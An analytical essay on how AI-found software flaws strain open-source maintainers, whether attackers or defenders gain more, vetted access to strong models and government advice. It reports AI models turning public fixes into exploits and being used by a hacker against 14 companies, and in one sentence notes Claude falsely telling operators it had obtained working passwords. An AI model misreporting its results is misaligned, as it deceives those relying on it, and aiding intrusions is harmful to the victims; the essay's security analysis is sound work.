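Better AI models can shorten the search for flaws without shortening the work of checking and fixing them. If a project can handle 10 reports a week and 30 arrive, its queue grows by 20 a week. In his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, cites the company Contrast Security's figures for an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line program, which cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, before anyone had fixed anything. Contrast sells security software, so it may have picked an extreme case, but half an hour per finding is less than the hours to days that Stenberg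 says each curl report takes.

### How a fix can help attackers

Anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program and see which lines changed. A change that fixes a vulnerability shows where the flaw was, and people who haven't updated still have that flaw. Attackers have long studied fixes to find such flaws, but doing so used to take skill and time.

Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can now turn public clues about a flaw into working exploits, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). This weakens embargoes, the agreements to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, because open-source developers often do much of their work in public.

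The clue can also appear long before the fix reaches users. Projects often repair their development code first and copy the fix into older versions later, or forget to. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) describes research into these "backport gaps", which used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find. Maintainers can look for them too, but closing them takes work. For its December release, the curl project had to copy 43 patches into three older versions.

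The usual advice is to release and install fixes faster. Many organisations are slow to install them because an update can break something else they depend on. According to Martin, the NCSC finds that even hackers linked to foreign states often get in through flaws that already have a fix.

### Anthropic's disclosure ledger

Anthropic's ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software is the fullest public record of how such flaws go from discovery to repair. In the ledger, "disclosed" means reported privately to maintainers, not made public. The table compares the figures Anthropic gave in May with its latest ones.

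| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over 23 weeks, the number of flaws waiting for a fix tripled, even though the share of flaws fixed doubled. The total reported grew by about 149 a week, while the total fixed grew by about 23.

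These figures make maintainers look somewhat slower than they are. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss those fixes. Many reports were also recent, and one sent in late October could hardly have led to a fix by 2 November. Maintainers also seem to deal with serious flaws first. In May, they had fixed 75 of the 530 flaws that Anthropic counted as high or critical (14%), compared with 6% of the total. Anthropic put the average time to fix a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average presumably leaves out unfixed flaws.

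Flaws also wait in a queue before they are reported to maintainers. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the 37,966 suspected flaws, and Anthropic says many confirmed ones are still unreported because it and the firms lack capacity. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an independent check. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. This gets reports out faster but leaves the triage to maintainers.

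Garrity (2026), writing for VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed the ledger about five months into the project. He counted 202 fixed flaws out of 26,153 findings, or 0.8%, and calculated that fewer than a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer. In 18 cases, the maintainers had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

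VulnCheck sells data that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities matter, so it benefits if people distrust the AI companies' own numbers. The 0.8% is also a harsh measure, because it counts flaws that maintainers haven't been told about and so can't fix. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes at the time, more than twice Garrity's count from the ledger. Garrity fairly criticises Anthropic for publishing two numbers that don't match. But even the higher number is a small share of the findings, and Anthropic itself says human triage is the step that limits the pace.

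### Companies and volunteers

Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster than open-source maintainers. In May, Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security tool had fixed over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. At that point, open-source maintainers had fixed 97 of the flaws Anthropic had sent them. The comparison is loose, since the customers' flaws may have been easier to fix or less serious, and the figures cover different numbers of developers. But Anthropic's explanation is sensible. A company's engineers can change their own code as soon as they find a problem, while volunteer maintainers have to handle reports from outsiders in their spare time.

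A company that runs its software as an online service can also install the fix on its own servers the same day, while volunteers who write a library have to wait for thousands of other developers to include the new version in their products.

Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* likewise describes the flood of junk reports as a much bigger problem for open source than for companies such as Microsoft and Google. But commercial products contain a great deal of open-source code, so if volunteers fall behind on fixing a library, its corporate users remain exposed too, unless they write the fix themselves.

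### Why more fixes can be good news

Software makers are releasing more fixes than ever. The Linux project patched about a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. In spring 2026, according to Stenberg, Microsoft fixed 167 flaws in one release, close to a record, and Oracle fixed at least 450. Chrome's count rose from 30 to 127 and Apple's from 20 to at least 52. Public records of new vulnerabilities are also growing. Google's monthly count more than doubled between January and August.

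These numbers are less alarming than they sound because they measure how many flaws people have found, not how many exist. One of Stenberg's slides reads, "These bugs already existed". The PHP flaws had been there for more than a decade. That month's count of vulnerabilities went up, but the servers became safer when their owners installed the fix. A program with no reported flaws may be very secure, or nobody may have looked for any.

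A rise in the number of flaws found is good news if developers fix flaws faster than they write new ones and users install the fixes. It would be worrying if the increase came mainly from new code, which is possible now that AI writes so much of it. The age and severity of the flaws help show which is happening. Stenberg says new findings in curl tend to be less serious, as one would expect if people have already found most of the worst flaws. Projects that have been examined less closely may still have many serious flaws to find.

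### The maintainers' workload

In 2025, many AI-written vulnerability reports were worthless. Stenberg's talk includes one that described a crash in curl in detail and included a debugging record, but the crash had never happened and the function it blamed didn't exist. Such reports take almost no effort to write, but maintainers have to spend time disproving them. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports to keep people from sending in machine-written guesses in the hope of money.

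The junk reports mostly stopped, but curl was still receiving many reports, about 10 a day in mid-October. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that by October the AI-aided reports were "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy". It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from ending the rewards, because the models improved too. Better reports can also mean more work, since maintainers can't dismiss them at a glance.

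A report can be accurate and still not describe a vulnerability. In November, Anthropic sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities in one email, at the project's request. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts.

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Stenberg still considers the reports high-quality, because 41 of the 45 pointed to something worth fixing. But the maintainers had to investigate 45 possible security problems to find five minor ones.

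PHP has a similar ratio. Between July and mid-October, its security team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, didn't work or didn't describe a vulnerability (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). Duplicates are common because many people run the same tools on the same code. Projects that depend on the code-hosting site GitHub to register their vulnerabilities can also wait weeks because GitHub has a backlog.

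In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says that a popular project used to get two or three reports of flaws a week, and that some now get hundreds at once. In a Linux Foundation survey, maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly because they need time to design fixes. The request is reasonable, but a flaw stays in the software while its report is held back, and someone else may find it in the meantime.

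In October, curl's maintainers made a more radical change by asking for all reports of low or medium severity to be posted in public, with only the more serious ones kept private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, calls this part of a "survival strategy" and says that over 90% of past reports fell below the threshold for secrecy. Attackers can read the public reports too, but the project accepts this small risk on minor flaws to get help from more people. The early results are encouraging, as volunteers have started picking up the public reports and proposing fixes. In one week in November, only eight new reports arrived, none of them a vulnerability. But in early December Anthropic sent 25 more findings, which the maintainers put off until after their next release.

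### Patches written by AI

AI can also write the fixes. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the competing systems together found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them (80%). They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11. In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its repair agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, each reviewed first by human researchers. The announcement did not include the number of patches that failed review, so it does not show how often CodeMender's patches are acceptable.

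There is little data on how often AI-written security patches are both correct and complete. For ordinary bugs, the best guide is the METR study described earlier, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), which found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the older models' changes that passed the automatic tests. A security patch also has to close every route to the flaw, while a test that reruns the original attack checks only one. In PHP, for example, researchers at three organisations reported attacks that all had the same underlying cause. PHP's incomplete October fix shows that people can miss a route too.

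A bad patch can create a vulnerability. In the one curl finding that was completely wrong, the AI's analysis was backwards, and its suggested change would have introduced the flaw it reported. This was only one case in 45, but a project that applied AI-written patches automatically would have added the flaw to its code.

Stenberg says that fixing a flaw in curl is usually quick once the maintainers have confirmed it, so faster patch-writing would help only a little there. The maintainers spend most of their time understanding the report and deciding whether it describes a vulnerability. At PHP, the hard part was choosing between fixes that each had drawbacks. AI may therefore save more time by sorting reports before they reach a maintainer. PHP's team uses an OpenAI system to test whether reported attacks work and to group reports that have the same cause, though a person still makes every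 decision. GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

AI also helps new people contribute. By late November, curl had accepted code from more than 200 people in 2026, more than in any earlier year, and Stenberg thinks AI gave many of them the help and confidence they needed. He welcomes them, but he now spends more time reviewing their work. Some don't seem to understand the changes their agents wrote, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026, so curl now limits each contributor to two open proposed changes at a time.

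## Who gains more, attackers or defenders

AI has sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them, which for now seems to favor attackers. Experts disagree about how long this will last. Anthropic expects defenders to have the advantage once the software industry has adjusted. Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the NCSC, thinks attackers can start using AI agents sooner than defenders can. Both could be right, since Anthropic is describing the long run and Chismon the present.

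### Anthropic's case for defence

Carlini and colleagues made the case when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Mozilla took part of it further two weeks later. It needs four things to be true:

- Defenders can search their own code before they release it.
- Flaws are finite, or at least become scarcer as developers fix them.
- Fixes reach the people who use the software.
- AI resembles fuzzing, which helped attackers too but ended up helping defenders more.

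The argument depends on the unstated assumption that people install fixes, because a flaw still endangers anyone who hasn't. Carlini and colleagues write that attackers could gain more in the short term if AI companies release their models carelessly, and that the transition "may be tumultuous regardless".

The most convincing argument that defenders gain more is that developers can search their code before release. They have the source code, know what the program should do and can examine a change on the day someone writes it. An attacker usually has to wait for the finished product and may never see its source code. But developers gain this advantage only if they do the search. In April, Carlini and colleagues thought that companies that had never used a language model to look for flaws could probably find many hundreds with models already on sale, which suggests that many developers had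 not yet used this advantage.

### The fuzzing comparison

When researchers first ran fuzzers on a large scale, some people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster. Attackers did, but fuzzing also became a standard defensive tool. OSS-Fuzz, for example, continuously tests important open-source programs. Attackers and defenders can both use language models too, and a developer can run them all day on unreleased code.

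The comparison with fuzzers is weaker for exploits. A fuzzer only produces a crash, and a skilled person then needed days or weeks to turn the flaw into a working exploit, which gave developers time to release a fix. Mythos Preview can both find flaws and write exploits for them. In one case, it built a Linux exploit in under a day, for less than $2,000, from public references to flaws that developers had already fixed.

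The change has also come much faster than it did with fuzzing, which developers had years to get used to. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". Defenders would want that imbalance, but it lasted only about a month, until Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Fuzzing also only finds flaws in programs. AI helps attackers write phishing emails, try stolen passwords and move through networks, and the history of fuzzing is not a basis for predicting whether attackers or defenders will gain more in those areas. Most of the AI-assisted attacks that governments described this autumn exploited familiar weaknesses of this kind rather than newly discovered flaws.

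The precedent therefore supports only the narrower claim that a tool for finding flaws can be worth more to developers than to attackers once developers use it routinely. It doesn't show that the flaws run out. Fuzzers tested FFmpeg for years without finding the 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found.

### Whether flaws run out

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, called the browser's defects "finite" and said defenders could "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

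His reasoning is better than the slogan. He argues that attackers had an advantage as long as skilled people could find flaws that automatic tools missed, because attackers could spend months looking for one flaw while defenders had to find them all. If a model can cheaply find anything a human can, that advantage shrinks. Mozilla also said it had seen no flaw from Mythos Preview that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If that remains true, AI is finding only flaws that attackers could already have found without it.

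Firefox's record is the best test of this. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports fixes for 22 flaws after a search with Opus 4.6, but Mythos Preview then found 271, and GPT-6 Cyber found more after that. It was clearly too early in April to talk of finding all the flaws, because a search finds only those the model can detect.

New code is the bigger problem. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, its developers fix 10% of the remaining ones each month, and new code adds 20 a month. The total falls until the fixes only keep pace with the additions:

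remaining flaws = flaws added each month / share fixed each month = 20 / 0.1 = 200

If AI doubles the amount of new code and nothing else changes, the total number of flaws settles at 400. If developers then use AI to catch 90% of the new flaws before release, it settles at 40. Some flaws are harder to find than others, so the last ones would take longer. The long-run total depends on how many new flaws get through and how fast developers fix them, not on the original 1,000, though clearing out those old flaws helps today's users.

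In a footnote, *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) also acknowledges that Mozilla's conclusion assumes software will remain comprehensible to people. If AI-assisted programming makes flaws more complex faster than AI-assisted analysis improves at finding them, attackers could regain their advantage. Veracode found that newer models write hardly safer code than older ones, which is a reason to take this risk seriously.

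### Whether fixes reach users

Schneier was sceptical of much that Anthropic said about Mythos. But in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), he agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can patch and get those patches to users quickly.

That condition doesn't yet hold outside a few well-run products. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Vulnerability Finding* charts the progress of Anthropic's open-source findings as of May, from 23,019 suspected flaws to 88 published advisories (notices that tell users about a flaw). Many of the rest were still awaiting human checks, so the chart exaggerates the failure to fix flaws, but by November Anthropic still knew of fixes for only 12% of the flaws it had reported to maintainers. The British government had the same problem in its own departments. *When AI leaves the lab*, its account of a pilot that used frontier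 models for defence, says that "Finding isn't the same as fixing", because every finding still had to join the existing queue for patching.

Even Firefox, which updates itself automatically, has a gap between when Mozilla publishes a security fix and when it ships the fix to users. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could use this gap to turn published fixes into exploits that needed one click from the user. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla could narrow the gap by publishing fixes later or shipping them sooner, but a volunteer project whose code reaches people through dozens of other products has much less control over when users get its fixes.

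Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* models the dependence on repair mathematically. In the model, attackers are ahead today, and defenders catch up only if they fix the flaws they find. This result partly reflects the model's assumptions, but the evidence from open source supports the same conclusion.

Anthropic's argument is therefore sound for software whose makers search every change for flaws and update users' copies automatically, but much weaker for other software. Anthropic also does not say how long "eventually" will take.

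### Chismon's case for attack

*One does not simply defend agentically* (Chismon, 2026) starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' are all political.

An attacker's agent can tell whether an exploit worked and, if it failed, try something else. A defender often has no such clear signal, since a quiet network may be safe or may contain an unnoticed intruder. Defenders also have to act on the live systems they are protecting. A bad patch can cut off everyone who works remotely, and a bad firewall rule can disrupt part of the business. Someone therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it, which slows defenders down. Martin reports Chismon's view that, to some board members, a defensive mistake that shuts down the company's IT would look much like a successful attack. Chismon concludes that AI-enabled attacks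 will probably grow while automated defence struggles to keep up.

He is mostly right about the signal, which helps explain why agents do so well on exploit tests and simulated networks. But the signal isn't perfect. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude told its operators it had obtained working passwords when it hadn't, and an agent has no simple way to tell which of a company's documents are worth stealing.

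His claim that attackers can afford to fail depends on whether anyone is watching. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of working. With nobody watching, an agent that keeps trying will almost certainly get in. Now suppose each failure also has a 10% chance of getting the agent noticed and locked out. Its chance of getting in before that happens is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.34

Even fairly poor monitoring cuts an attacker's chance of success from near certainty to about one in three, provided someone responds to the alarm. The NCSC observes that current attack frameworks are noisy, which suggests that the chance of noticing them could be much better than 10%. But an attacker who fails can move on to another company, so monitoring protects the company that has it more than it protects companies in general.

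The risk of stopping the business depends on the action. Suppose a defender's agent suspects that an intruder controls a machine and could disconnect it. Let p be the chance that the suspicion is right, S the loss that disconnecting would then prevent, and C the cost of disconnecting a healthy machine. Disconnecting is worthwhile when

p × S > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + S)

If disconnecting an employee's laptop over a false alarm costs $200, and disconnecting it during a real attack would prevent a $20,000 loss, the agent should act once it is about 1% sure the attack is real. If disconnecting the server that takes customers' orders would cost $1 million in a false alarm and prevent a $1 million loss in a real attack, the agent needs to be 50% sure. The NCSC's framework for judging automated defence fits this calculation. Its criteria are an action's reach and impact, how critical the system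 is, how predictable the result is, and whether the action can be reversed.

### What defenders can automate now

A lot of defensive work never touches a live system, which is the best reply to Chismon. Developers can test an AI-written patch on a copy of the program, and they get a clear signal of their own when a previously working exploit fails. Carlini and colleagues suggest using models to sort and merge vulnerability reports, look for mistakes in cloud settings and help move companies off old systems. They also expect more incidents than security teams have the staff to handle, and want models to sort the alerts and choose which ones a person should look at. A mistake in any of these jobs wastes time or leaves a problem undetected, but it doesn't shut down the company.

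Chismon accepts much of this. He recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for human analysts. His colleagues are more optimistic about finding flaws. An NCSC official quoted in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* said that the government was now finding vulnerabilities "that would have taken weeks or months to find", but did not say how many or how serious they were.

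Researchers have published much less evidence about AI that detects and stops intruders than about AI that acts as an intruder. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which accompanied a joint article with the NCSC, proposes using AI to harden systems and improve threat detection but reports no results. The small test of Claude as a phishing filter comes closest to evidence for defence, but it couldn't show whether the false alarms would be tolerable. Part of the difficulty, as Chismon describes, is that nobody can easily count the break-ins that a defender's agent prevented, whereas AISI can count the runs in which an agent takes over a simulated network.

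The British government is planning for automated defence anyway. Its Cyber Shield would use "red" agents to look for weaknesses and "blue" agents to defend against attacks as they happen, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. Computer Weekly reports that the agents might not always need human intervention. Chismon says making such actions safe enough is still an unsolved problem, and in October the NCSC (2026) added a chapter on AI to its published list of research problems. Until someone solves that safety problem, Chismon's argument holds for the most urgent part of defence, removing an intruder who is already inside, but it is much less persuasive about keeping intruders out.

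### Vetted access

If attackers gain first and defenders later, defenders need time. AI companies have tried to provide it by giving their strongest models to selected defenders before anyone else.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 partners. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Just Gave Defenders a Firehose. They’re Already Drowning* (2026) names Microsoft, Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among them, and reports $100 million in credits for using the model. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company held off on a general release because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong and precise enough to block misuse without also blocking defenders.

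Access has widened since then. In August, Anthropic added Mythos 5 to its Claude Security product and announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). In October, it launched a larger verification programme with three levels of access and said Glasswing's members would move to the level called Specialized Access.

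OpenAI followed a similar course with GPT-6 Astra, delaying parts of its development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It planned to open advanced security work to a small group of testers first, and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defence. Checks meant to keep criminals from using the model can therefore also hinder security teams outside the programme.

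Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, thinks the whole effort is hopeless. His *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) describes a careless hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Researchers who obtained the hacker's files found that he often gave vague, unskilled instructions and let the AI fill in the rest. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren argues that a free model could now do the same job, and that governments should focus on tightening security instead. The NCSC's November findings give him some support. Martin quotes the agency's view that attackers were combining their frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Those resellers let criminals use closed models without their own accounts.

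Uren is right that restricting the best models does little to prevent everyday hacking, which doesn't need them. But his argument doesn't show that restrictions are useless for rarer abilities, such as finding new flaws in a heavily tested browser. Even a few months' delay lets the browser's makers look for those flaws before attackers can use the models to find them.

According to Computer Weekly, Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, thinks security has rested on a rough balance in which the most dangerous capabilities stayed with the most capable actors, who had some sense of the risks of escalation. AI may end that balance by giving the same capabilities to people with less to lose.

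### How far behind open-weight models are

The value of restricted access depends largely on how soon anyone can download a model that is just as good. Researchers estimate this by finding the closed model whose scores an open-weight model matches and counting the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) applies this method to two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer figure for GLM-5.3, and The Decoder reports Lyptus Research's estimate.

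| Estimate | What the researchers tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Open-weight models released from January to September | 6 to 10 |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Time horizons on hacking tasks | 5.7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, separate hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, separate hacking tasks | 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, whole attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 |
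| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, an index of cyber ability | 6 to 7 |

AISI sums up its July results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, which understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on whole attacks. On "The Last Ones", that model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and wasn't the best closed model even then, so its lag must be longer than seven months. AISI treats the results on simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

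AISI measured a shorter lag in July than in 2025, but Epoch AI's October figure doesn't suggest that it is still shrinking. The two groups use different tests, so we can't tell from their figures whether it is. The lag could also grow for a while. AISI says its results don't show whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

When an open-weight model does catch up, it tends to be cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Such models also have few restraints. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it.

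### When repairs take longer than the lag

AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for defenders. The time that a particular defender has depends on when it gets the stronger model and how long its repairs take:

months exposed = wait for access + time to find, fix and install − lag

If the lag was six months, a founding Glasswing partner that needed one month for repairs had five months to spare. A company that first got a Mythos-class model in August, more than four months after the launch, had less than one month to spare if its repairs also took a month. A hospital that replaces a vulnerable scanner after ten years is exposed for at least nine and a half years.

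The same calculation applies to each new generation of models. A defender that always takes eight months will be exposed for two months each time to any flaw that the newer model can find and the older one couldn't. The lag also gives no protection once a fix is public, because attackers can learn from the fix where to look. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment used an open-weight model that anyone could have run.

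Anthropic seems to have expected a somewhat longer head start. Internet Governance Project's *AI Project Glasswing and the changing institutional economics of bugs* (2026) reports that in April the company expected others to have equivalent abilities within 6 to 18 months. The measured lags are at the short end of that range or below it. Vetted access gives defenders more time, but it mostly helps organisations that were already quick to fix flaws.

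### What governments advise

In June 2026, the Five Eyes countries' cybersecurity agencies warned in a joint call to action that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". They expected AI to transform attack and defence within months rather than years. Uren reads the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep these abilities from criminals.

The NCSC published more specific advice on 1 December, with the Zero Energy results. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency told organisations to start with the systems they expose to the internet. They should disconnect any that don't need to be online, put many of the rest behind a login or a private network, and install patches "within hours (rather than days)". They should plan to replace or remove any internet-facing system that they can't scan, patch or monitor,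 and assume until then that an attacker may already control it. The NCSC also recommends passkeys, tested backups and practice in responding to incidents. It thinks risk assessments from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date.

The agency wrote that the Zero Energy results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today, but it expects open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would mean open-weight models reach that level between March and June 2027.

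Patching within hours conflicts with Chismon's warning, since a rushed patch is the kind of defensive mistake that can stop a business. The NCSC's order of priorities eases the conflict, because a company that has taken half its systems off the internet has half as many to patch in a hurry and can test patches for the disconnected ones at a more normal pace. Disconnecting a system also protects it from flaws nobody has found yet, at least until an attacker gets inside the network.

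### Who is better off

Large technology firms are the most likely to gain, because they got the strongest models early, can change their own code and can often install a fix on their own servers the same day. Anthropic's argument applies well to them. A large bank or manufacturer is in a more mixed position, because it runs thousands of programs that other companies wrote and an outage would anger its board.

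Volunteer-run software projects get free reports of flaws found by AI, and fixing those flaws adds to their work. The fixes make their code safer, and money such as Anthropic's $35 million fund may help. But in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), the NCSC expects patches for "decades of technical debt", and in open source much of that work falls to people with other jobs. Until they catch up, more people, including some attackers, will know about the flaws in their code.

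Small organisations rarely write software, so who gains more depends mostly on who maintains their systems. A shop that uses an online accounting service gets fixes automatically, but one that runs its own old server doesn't, and it has no staff to respond to an alarm. The NCSC thinks it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet standards such as Cyber Essentials, the government's certificate for basic precautions. Attackers currently have the advantage over these organisations, though cheap precautions would remove much of it.

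Systems that nobody can update are worse off. Factory controllers, medical devices and programs whose makers have gone out of business keep every flaw that anyone finds in them, so each discovery helps attackers permanently. Owners can only isolate or replace them. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place and calls for urgent investment. But RUSI, a British defence think tank, suggests that if both sides have similar AI, the advantage will move to areas where people still add something, including operations against physical equipment. An attacker may therefore still need rare expertise to seriously damage a power station, although an AI model has already completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system.

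Better software does little for people targeted by fraud. Nobody can search a person for weaknesses and send out a fix, and a trick that no longer fools one employee may still fool the next. Fraudsters also have the clear signal Chismon describes, because the money either arrives or doesn't. The most helpful defences work even when the victim believes the story, and some are easier to automate than the defence of a company network. If a bank's system wrongly delays a payment for a few hours, for example, the customer is annoyed but can still pay later. If a needless delay costs the equivalent of $20 and a fraud would take $2,000, the bank should hold the payment once the chance of fraud passes about 1%.
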